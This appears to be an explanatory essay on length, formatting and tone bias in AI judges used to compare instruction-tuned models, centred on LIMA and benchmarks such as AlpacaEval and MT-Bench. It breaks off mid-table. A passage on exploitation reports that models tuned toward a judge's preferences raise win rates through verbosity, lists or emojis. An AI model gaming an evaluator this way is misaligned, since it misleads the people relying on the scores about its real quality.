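# Length and style bias in judging small-data instruction-tuned models

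## How small-data tuned models are compared, and where style enters

In language model evaluation, length bias is a tendency to prefer the longer of two answers by more than its content warrants. Style bias is broader and also covers formatting, tone and layout. Both affect how to assess a claim several research groups have made since 2023, that a language model tuned on about a thousand examples can rival models tuned on far more. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from a person or another language model reading two answers and choosing one. If length, bullet points and a confident tone swayed those choices, then part of the reported success is due to presentation, and the dispute is over how large that part is.

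### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. This training, called pretraining, uses a very large body of text. It gives the model a good deal of knowledge but does not make it answer questions reliably. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares answers from LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. Asked for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B produced a numbered list in which every item was a variation on "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

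That further training is called instruction tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers and continue training the base model on these pairs. Some collections contain millions of pairs, but small-data tuning uses roughly 1,000 to 10,000. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used exactly 1,000.

### Grading without an answer key

Checked-answer benchmarks test abilities that are easy to grade. Their questions, such as multiple-choice questions and sums, have right answers, so a program can mark thousands of responses without relying on anyone's opinion. But people mostly want assistants for requests that have no answer key, such as writing a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, one of the sample questions in Zheng and colleagues' paper.

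Older automatic metrics scored an answer by counting the words it shared with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that such metrics do poorly on stories and instructional texts. Two good posts about Hawaii, for example, may have few phrases in common. Adding references doesn't help much because, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, it is hard to collect a set diverse enough to cover all the valid answers.

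So researchers turned to preferences. In a pairwise comparison, a person or a language model sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the rules allow it. Much of the appeal of using a model as the judge is its lower cost. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, a thousand comparisons cost $300 with crowd workers and $13.60 with its original GPT-4 judge.

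Studies usually summarize many comparisons as a win rate against a baseline, a fixed model whose answers are compared with those of every tested model. Each verdict counts as 1 if the tested model wins, 0 if the baseline wins and one half for a tie. The win rate is 100 times the average over all prompts, and 50% means the judge has no overall preference. Some studies, including that of Zhou and colleagues, also report wins and ties added together, which gives a higher figure. A win rate is meaningful only for a given baseline and judge. Alpaca-7B, an early tuned model, scored 26.5% on the first version of AlpacaEval and 2.6% on the second, which used a stronger baseline and a new judge.

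AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into a public demonstration of the Alpaca model. The first version used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. The second uses GPT-4 Turbo for both, and the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better instead of a yes or no. The software shuffles the order of the two answers because early judges tended to favor whichever came first. This bias seems to have faded. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five newer judges on pairs of identical answers and found almost no preference for either position.

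MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and covers eight categories such as writing, math and coding with ten questions apiece. The judge can compare two models' answers, but single-answer grading is more common. In this method, GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10, and the model's result is the average of its 160 scores. In the original paper, LLaMA-13B got 2.61 and GPT-4 got 8.99. Absolute scores are easy to produce for a new model, but they are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes.

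The MT-Bench pairwise and scoring prompts both list "level of detail" among the qualities to consider, but only the pairwise prompt tells the judge not to let length influence the evaluation. A judge grading a model from 1 to 10 is therefore instructed to reward detail without being warned about the length that usually comes with it.

### Two routes from tuning to verdict

Tuning changes the style of a model's answers and can also change their content, including whether they are correct, whether they do what the user asked, and what they include. Content and style both affect the judge's verdict, so the tuning set can change the win rate through either one. Dubois and colleagues describe a similar causal structure, in which the model's quality affects the judge directly and also indirectly, through features such as length. The judge returns one verdict per prompt, which doesn't show how much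 each effect contributed.

Style can easily affect comparisons of small-data tuned models, because whoever picks the thousand training examples also picks a manner of writing. Zhou and colleagues wanted answers in a uniform style, and among other filters they dropped any Stack Exchange answer shorter than 1,200 characters. That is a legitimate choice, but it means that comparing their model with one tuned on other data also compares the writing styles the two models learned.

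Suppose two models, Short and Long, come from the same base model and differ only in their tuning examples. An expert checks their answers to 1,000 prompts and finds that both models answer the same 700 correctly. Short's answers average 150 words and Long's average 300. A judge compares the answers and prefers Long's 600 times, for a win rate of 60%.

Equal accuracy would predict 500 wins for each model, so something else produced Long's extra 100. A bias toward length need not be strong to do this. If the judge picks the longer answer on 200 of the 1,000 prompts and splits its verdicts evenly on the other 800, Long wins 600. The same judge could also put a worse model ahead. If Long wins only 40% of the 800 prompts decided on content, it gets 320 wins there and 200 for length, and still leads with 52%. The two models would tie if Long won 37.5% of the prompts decided on content.

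But the 60% could also be deserved. Two correct answers can differ in usefulness, and perhaps Long's extra 150 words include a worked example that readers found helpful. We can't tell from the win rate alone.

### Error, legitimate preference and exploitation

Discussions of style bias often run together three things that call for different responses.

Style enters most plainly through error, when the judge mistakes it for correctness or substance. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) formalizes this. Let s be the judge's score, x the original input, and T(x) the input with the answer's surface altered but its factual content and logical structure unchanged. An unbiased judge satisfies E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)], meaning the expected score stays the same. A test for Short and Long would pad Short's answers to 300 words without adding information. If Short then won more often, the judge would be making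 a mistake.

A preference for a longer or better-organized answer is legitimate when that answer serves the reader better. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that a good part of what looks like length bias is legitimate preference. They split the quality of an answer into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. When they repeated a GPT-4 answer three times, the result lost to the original more often than it won. When they asked GPT-4 for detailed answers, the win rate went up. Their judge, also GPT-4, was therefore not choosing answers by length alone.

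This only partly justifies the judge's preference. Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much information a text contains given the prompt, which doesn't capture whether anyone wanted that information. In one of their examples, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive, and GPT-4 preferred an answer of well over 500 words while people preferred the shorter one.

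Comparing a judge's choices with people's is the obvious way to tell error from legitimate preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models (models trained to score answers as people would) conflicted with it in only about 15% of cases for list formatting, because people liked the lists too, but in more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. People therefore seem to mostly share the models' preference for lists, but the preference for jargon seems to be the models' error.

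Human raters can also mistake length for quality. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the research project from which AlpacaEval grew, reports that human raters chose the longer output 62% of the time and simulated raters 64%. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a single human rater agreed with the majority of the other raters 65.7% of the time, while a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time. The maintainers suspect that their annotation process is responsible and say that their crowd workers tended to favor length and lists over factual accuracy, though longer answers in that collection may usually have been better. If the maintainers are right, a judge that matches those workers shares their bias, and its agreement with humans does not show that it judges quality well.

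Still, style can be a legitimate reason to prefer a model's answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that style is central to the value users get from training on human preferences, and that the label "just style transfer" has held back the field's reputation. This seems right, since people read the answers and a clear layout saves them effort. But it supports only the claim that a tuned model is more pleasant to use, not that it knows or reasons as much as its competitor.

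Exploitation differs from both because it concerns how a model was developed, not whether a given verdict is sound. A developer tunes a model towards whatever the judge scores highly, and the win rate rises faster than anything users would care about. Changing the prompt can shift the win rate substantially, even when the model's weights stay the same. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's baseline model with its own ordinary answers, against which it scores 50% by construction. It scored 64.3% when prompted to answer with as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when prompted to be as concise as it could while still giving the necessary information. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can climb public rankings in a similar way with lists, links, bold text and emojis.

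A team that tries ten tuning sets and keeps the one with the best win rate will drift towards long answers if the judge favours them, even if nobody on the team has thought about length. AlpacaEval's designers at first left length uncorrected because people showed a similar preference for length in the data they had examined. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues write, AI systems could exploit this preference more than human judges would probably have allowed. The designers later added a statistical correction, the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length.

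### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough for tuning. They interpret their preference results as strong support for the hypothesis.

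Critics have complained that the terms of the superficial alignment hypothesis are loose. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose a measurable replacement, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, with and without access to the pretrained model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many hard tasks, access to the model makes a short program sufficient. A task includes its scoring function, which can be a judge. A few kilobytes of adaptation that earn a high score from a judge biased toward long answers would count as a short program, as would a few kilobytes that earn a high score on checked math problems, but the two results are evidence of quite different things.

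If a model tuned on a thousand examples wins its comparisons mostly on style, the result partly supports the hypothesis, which predicts that tuning teaches style and that a thousand examples are enough to teach it. But the same result weakens the claim that the model matches stronger ones, because the judge was responding to the one thing that a small tuning set can easily supply.

Zheng and colleagues happened to run a small version of this test. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on about 3,000 selected conversations, and separately on their full collection, which had about 77 times as many tokens. They scored the tuned models on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a checked-answer benchmark of multiple-choice questions across many school and professional subjects.

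| Model | MT-Bench (GPT-4 judge, 1 to 10) | MMLU (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no tuning | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| Tuned on about 3,000 conversations | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| Tuned on the full collection | 6.00 | 47.1 |

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rated the model tuned on 3,000 conversations practically equal to the one tuned on the whole collection. Anyone who saw only those scores would have concluded that the small set was as good as the full one. But the two models were almost ten points apart on MMLU, where the model tuned on the small set scored barely higher than the base model. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small, high-quality set can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers without significantly improving MMLU. The quick change in style fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well. The full collection's jump to 47.1 on MMLU fits less well, because on a strict reading more tuning should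 not raise a knowledge-test score by that much, unless the base model already had the knowledge and needed the extra data to learn to show it. These results come from one small model from 2023, and multiple-choice questions cover only part of what users ask for.

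## Judges shown the same content in different styles

The gap between MT-Bench and MMLU in Zheng and colleagues' small test is what we would expect from a judge that rewards style. But two tuned models differ in content as well as style, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. A more direct test is to rewrite one answer in another style and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Few rewrites keep the content exactly the same (shortening a text usually removes some information), which limits what several of the experiments below can show.

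### Padding, brevity and bad grammar

GPT-4 scored most of the early small-data models, so tests of judges from its generation are the most relevant to those models' scores. Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased copy in front of the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), and GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). All three judges reliably declared a tie between identical answers, so the failures came from the padding.

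Preference results from GPT-3.5 or Claude-v1 are therefore far more suspect than those from GPT-4. But the test used only 23 answers and crude padding, and a judge that rejects a repetitive list may still favor longer answers in subtler cases.

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, half about 100 words long and half about 50. Some answers were correct. Others contained minor factual errors, such as invented names, or major ones, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The rest had no factual errors but imitated a learner of English, with spelling or grammar mistakes. Wu and Aji checked all the answers by hand and edited those that didn't fit their intended type. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers then compared the answers in pairs, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

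They summarized the verdicts as Elo ratings, a system from chess. A version rated R_A has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)) against one rated R_B, so a 100-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 64%. The table gives the ratings for five of the versions. The last column comes from a separate run in which GPT-4 judged accuracy alone.

| Version | Crowd | Experts | Claude-1 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, accuracy only |
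|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1320 | 1482 | 1200 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1052 | 1096 | 1158 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1182 | 1206 | 993 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 979 | 861 | 794 |
| Grammar mistakes only, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 904 | 771 | 1018 |

GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short answers with none, which corresponds to a win rate of about 65%. The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. This preference may be partly legitimate, because a 50-word answer contains less information and the judging prompt asked about the level of detail.

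GPT-4's penalty for grammar mistakes is harder to justify. It rated answers with grammar mistakes but no factual errors below answers with major factual errors, while the experts rated the ungrammatical answers more than 200 points higher. Most users would presumably agree with the experts, since factual errors do more harm than clumsy English.

When GPT-4 was asked to judge only accuracy, it rated the short correct answers well above the long ones with minor errors. So it could detect many of the errors, but gave them less weight than length when it judged overall quality. Even in the accuracy-only run, it didn't separate style from accuracy completely, because it rated the answers with grammar mistakes 182 points below the correct ones of the same length.

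### Rewriting one model's answers

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had done well on Arena-Hard-Auto. In this benchmark, a judge compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of an early version of GPT-4. The researchers made one kind of change to all the answers, had GPT-4o-mini judge them again, and recorded how much of its original score the model lost.

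| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Bland: as few different words as possible | 8% |
| Wrong: one important fact changed | 13% |
| Concise: compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic: a rude and jeering tone | 96% |

These are relative losses, so a model with a 40% win rate would fall to about 35% with the wrong answers and about 15% with the concise ones. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges are highly critical of unconventional style and fairly lenient about major factual errors.

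The comparison between these numbers is less fair than it looks, because the researchers changed only one fact in each answer. Their printed example is a page-long plan for building a chatbot, in which one line now advises the user to leave the data from PDF files unnormalized and inconsistently formatted. A reader who spotted that line might still find the plan useful. Wu and Aji put about three major errors into 100 words, and GPT-4's rating fell by 621 points, compared with 386 points for halving the length of a correct answer. How much a judge lowers its rating for errors thus seems to depend on how much of the answer they affect.

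The concise answers also lost content. GPT-4o-mini wrote them under instructions to leave factual claims unchanged but remove "helpful tips and commentary". The shortened chatbot plan still names most of the recommended software libraries but no longer explains the purpose of those that read PDF files. Some of the 63% is therefore a fair penalty for a less helpful answer. But the judge's instructions included conciseness among the criteria and ruled out favoring longer responses, so a loss this large suggests a bias toward length.

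The instructions also specified a friendly, conversational tone, so a judge that lowered scores for sarcasm was following them. Still, it is hard to see why a model should lose almost its entire score over tone when most of the information was still there.

In the second part of the study, Feuer and colleagues asked judges to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. They computed each model's score on every criterion and its overall score, then measured how strongly each criterion correlated with the overall score across models. The figures below are averages over four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

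| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The judge wrote the style score and the overall verdict in the same reply, so the correlation in the first row doesn't prove that style decides the verdict. If the judge favored an answer for any reason, it could have raised the style score along with the others, and the correlation would be just as high. Feuer and colleagues' factor analysis, a method for finding groups of scores that vary together, supports this explanation. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, the scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one common factor, which the researchers called "quality".

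The study's instructions defined good style as varied vocabulary and creativity, without long lists or formulaic introductions. The researchers themselves described the high-scoring model's answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite". If judges gave such answers high marks for style, the marks probably reflected a general impression rather than the qualities in the definition.

A better design would collect each score in a separate query, as Wu and Aji did. The correlations alone are weak evidence that style drives the verdict. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the answers directly, and it supports the more modest conclusion that judges of this generation could take away most of a model's score for changes that left most of the content of its answers intact.

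### Confident wording and missed errors

People show a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. A hidden instruction told the model to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain, and a baseline had neither. Crowd workers then marked the factual errors. The researchers checked about 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

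| Tone | Answers marked as containing a factual error, by crowd workers | By the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, but the crowd workers reported the fewest there. The workers reported errors at about one eleventh of the researchers' rate in the assertive condition and at more than half of it in the cautious condition. The workers had instructions to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, so they either skipped this step or did it less carefully when a text sounded confident.

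The models wrote new answers for each condition, so the content was not strictly the same. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between the two columns is therefore more informative than either column alone. The researchers' rates also come from only about 60 answers per condition, and the researchers were checking answers in a study they had designed. The cautious and assertive gaps (5 points and 22 points) differ enough that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of the difference.

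Separate groups of workers rated the answers for assertiveness and for overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since better answers may sound more assertive. In a related experiment they estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

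A team doing small-data tuning can therefore gain preference votes through the tone of its examples. If a thousand confident examples teach a model to sound sure, human raters may report fewer errors in its answers even when it makes just as many.

Tone also affects model judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested them with phrases that express certainty or doubt without changing whether the answer is correct. Most of the judges were biased against such phrases, especially those expressing doubt. The study's human judges went by correctness, unlike Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers. How much tone misleads people therefore probably depends on the task and on how easily they can check the answer.

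### Markdown and length in newer judges

Most of the judges above are now obsolete, and newer ones have a different mix of biases. Soumik tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers written to have the same content. For each of 50 questions, the formatting test paired an answer in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) with one in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

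The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown answer minus the share for the prose answer:

b = P(markdown preferred) − P(prose preferred)

The score b runs from −1 to 1, and a judge with no preference scores 0. Since a win rate counts ties as one half, b converts to a win rate of 50 + 50b percent. A judge with b = +0.76 would give a model that writes in markdown a win rate of 88% against an equally good model that writes in prose.

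Soumik measured length bias with the same formula, using pairs in which a model had expanded an answer, from 64 to 178 words on average, without adding facts. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer answer. The last column of the table shows how often each judge chose markdown on 30 of the formatting pairs, which two people also judged.

| Judge | Markdown over prose (b) | Longer over shorter (b) | Markdown chosen on 30 pairs |
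|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two human readers | – | – | 57% |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, while no judge's score for position bias exceeded 0.04. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral on length. Llama's length bias was slightly larger than its formatting bias, although Soumik calls formatting the dominant bias in every model.

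The two human readers chose markdown only 57% of the time, which suggests that the four judges overvalue it. But one reader, Soumik, had designed the test, and the two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Their combined figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which puts Llama's 73% just outside the range and the other three judges' figures well outside it. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' larger test, people mostly shared the models' preference for lists.

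The preference also varied by subject. On math questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown answer every time, while on creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. Part of the preference may be legitimate, since headings and lists help more with a worked calculation than with a story. But choosing markdown every time on math is still hard to justify when the content is the same.

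Asking a judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the preference for markdown, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. But it increased GPT-4o's length bias, moving the score from −0.04 to +0.26.

A larger study seems to contradict the results on length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, compare 2,391 pairs of real MT-Bench answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. For Llama 3.3-70B, which strongly preferred the longer answer in Soumik's test, it was 0.0011.

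The two studies measure different things. Real answers differ in quality as well as length, and a judge that decides mainly by quality might use length only when the answers are otherwise equal. A correlation this close to zero is also hard to interpret, because even a fair judge should show some correlation if better models tend to write longer answers. Norman and colleagues limit their claim to the single set of judging instructions they used. Their results also qualify the encouraging result on position bias, since Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one position about 62% of the time on real answers.

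Unlike earlier models, those released in 2026 may favor shorter answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five of the newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used 500 questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other, and padded either the clearer answer or the less clear one. They counted a judge as biased if padding changed clearly more than 5% of its verdicts, beyond those that change when the judge sees the same prompt again.

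Padding biased all five judges when it was added to the better answer and none when it was added to the worse one. These judges therefore no longer seem to reward padding, and they may penalize it. They were instructed to ignore length, so a penalty is technically an error. But the original answers differed only in clarity, and padding makes an answer less clear, so some of the changed verdicts could be reasonable.

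Cheaper judges may bring back style bias. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and cost far less to run. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, a typical model chose it 42% of the time, down from 99%.

### When one answer is wrong

In most of these newer tests both answers were acceptable, so there was little difference in quality to weigh against style. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) set style against correctness. They used questions with known answers and had a model rewrite the responses so that the wrong one always had the more attractive style. In the confidence test, the wrong answer was assertive and the right one hesitant. In the formatting test, the wrong answer had typeset equations and labeled steps,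 and the right one was plain text. Each test had 500 pairs.

They also tried having judges correct themselves, which they call self-debiasing. The judge first gives a verdict as usual. It then gets a description of the bias in question, writes a critique of whether that bias influenced its verdict, and decides again. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer before and after this step.

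| Judge | Confidence test, before → after | Formatting test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% → 99.4% | 97.6% → 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% → 96.2% | 95.2% → 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 91.2% → 95.6% |

All three judges were right more than 90% of the time before any correction. Together with Soumik's results, this suggests that style mostly affects how recent judges choose between two good answers and seldom leads them to prefer a wrong one. However, the two studies used different judges, and the claim is safest for questions whose answers a judge can check for itself. Many of the prompts used to compare small-data models are open-ended and have several acceptable answers, so style can decide a large share of the verdicts on them.

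Self-debiasing removed about half of the errors that Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b made on the confidence test, and it also helped on formatting. Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the same pairs without the changes in style, so some of the original errors may have been mistakes unrelated to style that a second look would have caught. With a simple warning about formatting in the prompt, accuracy fell slightly for all three judges. Claude Opus 4.6 also didn't improve on formatting when the critique asked about bias without naming the type, though at 97.6% it had little room to improve.

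## The LIMA thousand examples, judged by preference and by benchmarks

The best-known test of small-data tuning used open-ended prompts, where style can easily determine which answer a judge prefers. Zhou and colleagues tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples and named the result LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment". People and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of five other assistants, but the researchers ran no benchmarks that check whether answers are correct. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) later tuned other base models on the same thousand examples and used both kinds of test, which gave conflicting results about how good the examples were.

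### LIMA's examples and test prompts

Zhou and colleagues took 400 of the training examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The answers average about 685 tokens, and the wikiHow articles make up more than half of the answer text.

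The researchers deliberately made the style uniform. Besides short Stack Exchange answers, they filtered out those that were written in the first person or mentioned other answers, but they kept lists and code blocks. In their own answers, they aimed for a single tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. They report that this consistent format generally improved the model in preliminary experiments.

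The test has 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by the researchers. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge "significant contact" between the groups. Of the 50 test prompts they examined closely, 43 had a training example in a somewhat related format, such as advice or letter writing. The test therefore probably favors LIMA a little over competitors tuned on other material.

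Crowd workers saw each prompt with two unlabeled answers in random order. They had to imagine asking a super-intelligent assistant the question, then choose the better answer or say that neither was significantly better. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with the same instructions.

### LIMA against five assistants

The table shows how often LIMA won, tied and lost, and the resulting win rates.

| Competitor | People: win / tie / loss (%) | Win rate | GPT-4: win / tie / loss (%) | Win rate |
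|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | 63.5% | 64 / 19 / 17 | 73.5% |
| DaVinci003 | 44 / 21 / 35 | 54.5% | 54 / 23 / 23 | 65.5% |
| Bard | 33 / 25 / 42 | 45.5% | 27 / 26 / 47 | 40.0% |
| Claude | 24 / 22 / 54 | 35.0% | 14 / 23 / 63 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4 | 18 / 25 / 57 | 30.5% | 19 / 15 / 66 | 26.5% |

The paper's abstract highlights that people found LIMA's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, a figure that counts every tie in LIMA's favor. Counted the same way, GPT-4's answers were as good as LIMA's or better in 82% of cases. LIMA's results are still strong for a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples. With 300 prompts, the human win rates have a margin of error of about five points either way, so people rated LIMA roughly level with DaVinci003 (OpenAI's text-davinci-003) and Google's Bard, clearly ahead of Alpaca, and clearly behind Claude and GPT-4.

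Only the comparison with Alpaca 65B isolates the effect of the tuning data. Zhou and colleagues made Alpaca 65B by tuning LIMA's base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, whereas the other four assistants have different base models. But length could easily have affected this comparison. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned a smaller base model separately on LIMA's examples, Alpaca's thousand longest examples and the full Alpaca set. The first two resulting models gave answers of about the same length, and these were longer than the answers from the model tuned on the full Alpaca set.

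GPT-4's verdicts were more lopsided than people's in all five comparisons. Its verdicts gave LIMA a win rate ten points higher against Alpaca and almost ten points lower against Claude. GPT-4 could have been a more consistent judge, since random verdicts pull a win rate towards 50%. It could also have favoured long, structured answers more than people did, if LIMA wrote more of them than Alpaca and fewer than Claude. Zhou and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so we can't tell from the win rates which explanation is right.

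LIMA measured agreement between judges on 50 comparisons. Two judges scored a point for the same verdict and half a point if only one of them declared a tie. Crowd workers scored 82% with each other and 78% with GPT-4, while guessing would give about 53%, so the verdicts were clearly not random. But, as with AlpacaEval's crowd workers, agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias towards length.

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers by hand. They found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 that failed to meet the requirements of the prompt. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 9 answers were excellent, 7 were acceptable and 4 failed. This is useful evidence that LIMA usually did what the user asked. But we can learn little from it about how LIMA compares with models tuned on more data, because the researchers were grading their own model and didn't grade any other model's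 answers on the same scale.

### Where the LIMA study left style uncontrolled

Zhou and colleagues controlled the style of the training answers, but they did not tell the judges to disregard length or formatting, and they did not correct the results for either.

In one part of the study, the grading instructions explicitly rewarded layout. To learn what makes a good tuning set, the researchers tuned 7-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 or more examples and had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. An answer could earn a 5 for being detailed and insightful, but the description of a 6 called for "explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists".

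Models tuned on filtered Stack Exchange answers averaged 3.83, compared with 3.33 for models tuned on unfiltered ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to quality. However, the filter also removed short answers, so training on the filtered set probably made the model write longer responses too.

The evidence that more data doesn't help came from the same judge, whose grades stayed flat when the researchers increased the filtered set from 2,000 examples to 32,000. The wording of the top grade may not have mattered much, since averages below 4 suggest that few answers came near it. But GPT-3.5 had nearly always chosen the padded answer in Zheng and colleagues' test. If a judge like that responds mostly to style, flat grades might only mean that 2,000 examples were enough for the model to learn the style. The grades can't show whether the extra 30,000 examples made the models more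 accurate.

### The same examples on checked-answer benchmarks

Jha and colleagues tuned two of MosaicML's base models on the company's own instruction sets, MPT-7B on Instruct-v1 (59,300 examples) and MPT-30B on Instruct-v3 (56,200). Most answers in these sets are shorter than a paragraph. One prompt asks which of the hyoshigi and the ronroco is a string instrument and which is percussion, and the answer is six words long. Instruct-v3 also contains math problems and long passages with questions about them.

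To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their content, the researchers also tuned models on random subsets of the Instruct sets, using 5,000 examples for the 7B model and 1,000 for the 30B model. They tuned other models on LIMA's examples, either alone or combined with a subset.

For the benchmarks they used MosaicML's Eval Gauntlet, which combines 34 tests in five categories. Where guessing can earn marks, the Gauntlet converts accuracy a into a score that excludes them:

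score = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here c is the accuracy of random guessing. A model that answers 30% of four-option questions correctly scores (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.07.

For the preference test, GPT-4 compared answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts and had to choose a winner. It was instructed to rank the answers as most humans would, so it was predicting human preference rather than checking correctness. The last column below shows each model's win rate against the model of the same size tuned only on LIMA.

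| Model and tuning set | Gauntlet average | Reading comprehension | MMLU (% correct) | Win rate against LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no tuning | 0.333 | 0.380 | 28.0 | – |
| 7B, LIMA (1,000) | 0.341 | 0.372 | 29.0 | – |
| 7B, Instruct subset (5,000) | 0.356 | 0.417 | 31.7 | 40.9% |
| 7B, full Instruct (59,300) | 0.360 | 0.434 | 31.6 | 45.3% |
| 7B, subset and LIMA (6,000) | 0.349 | 0.407 | 30.8 | 65.1% |
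| 30B, no tuning | 0.429 | 0.484 | 48.3 | – |
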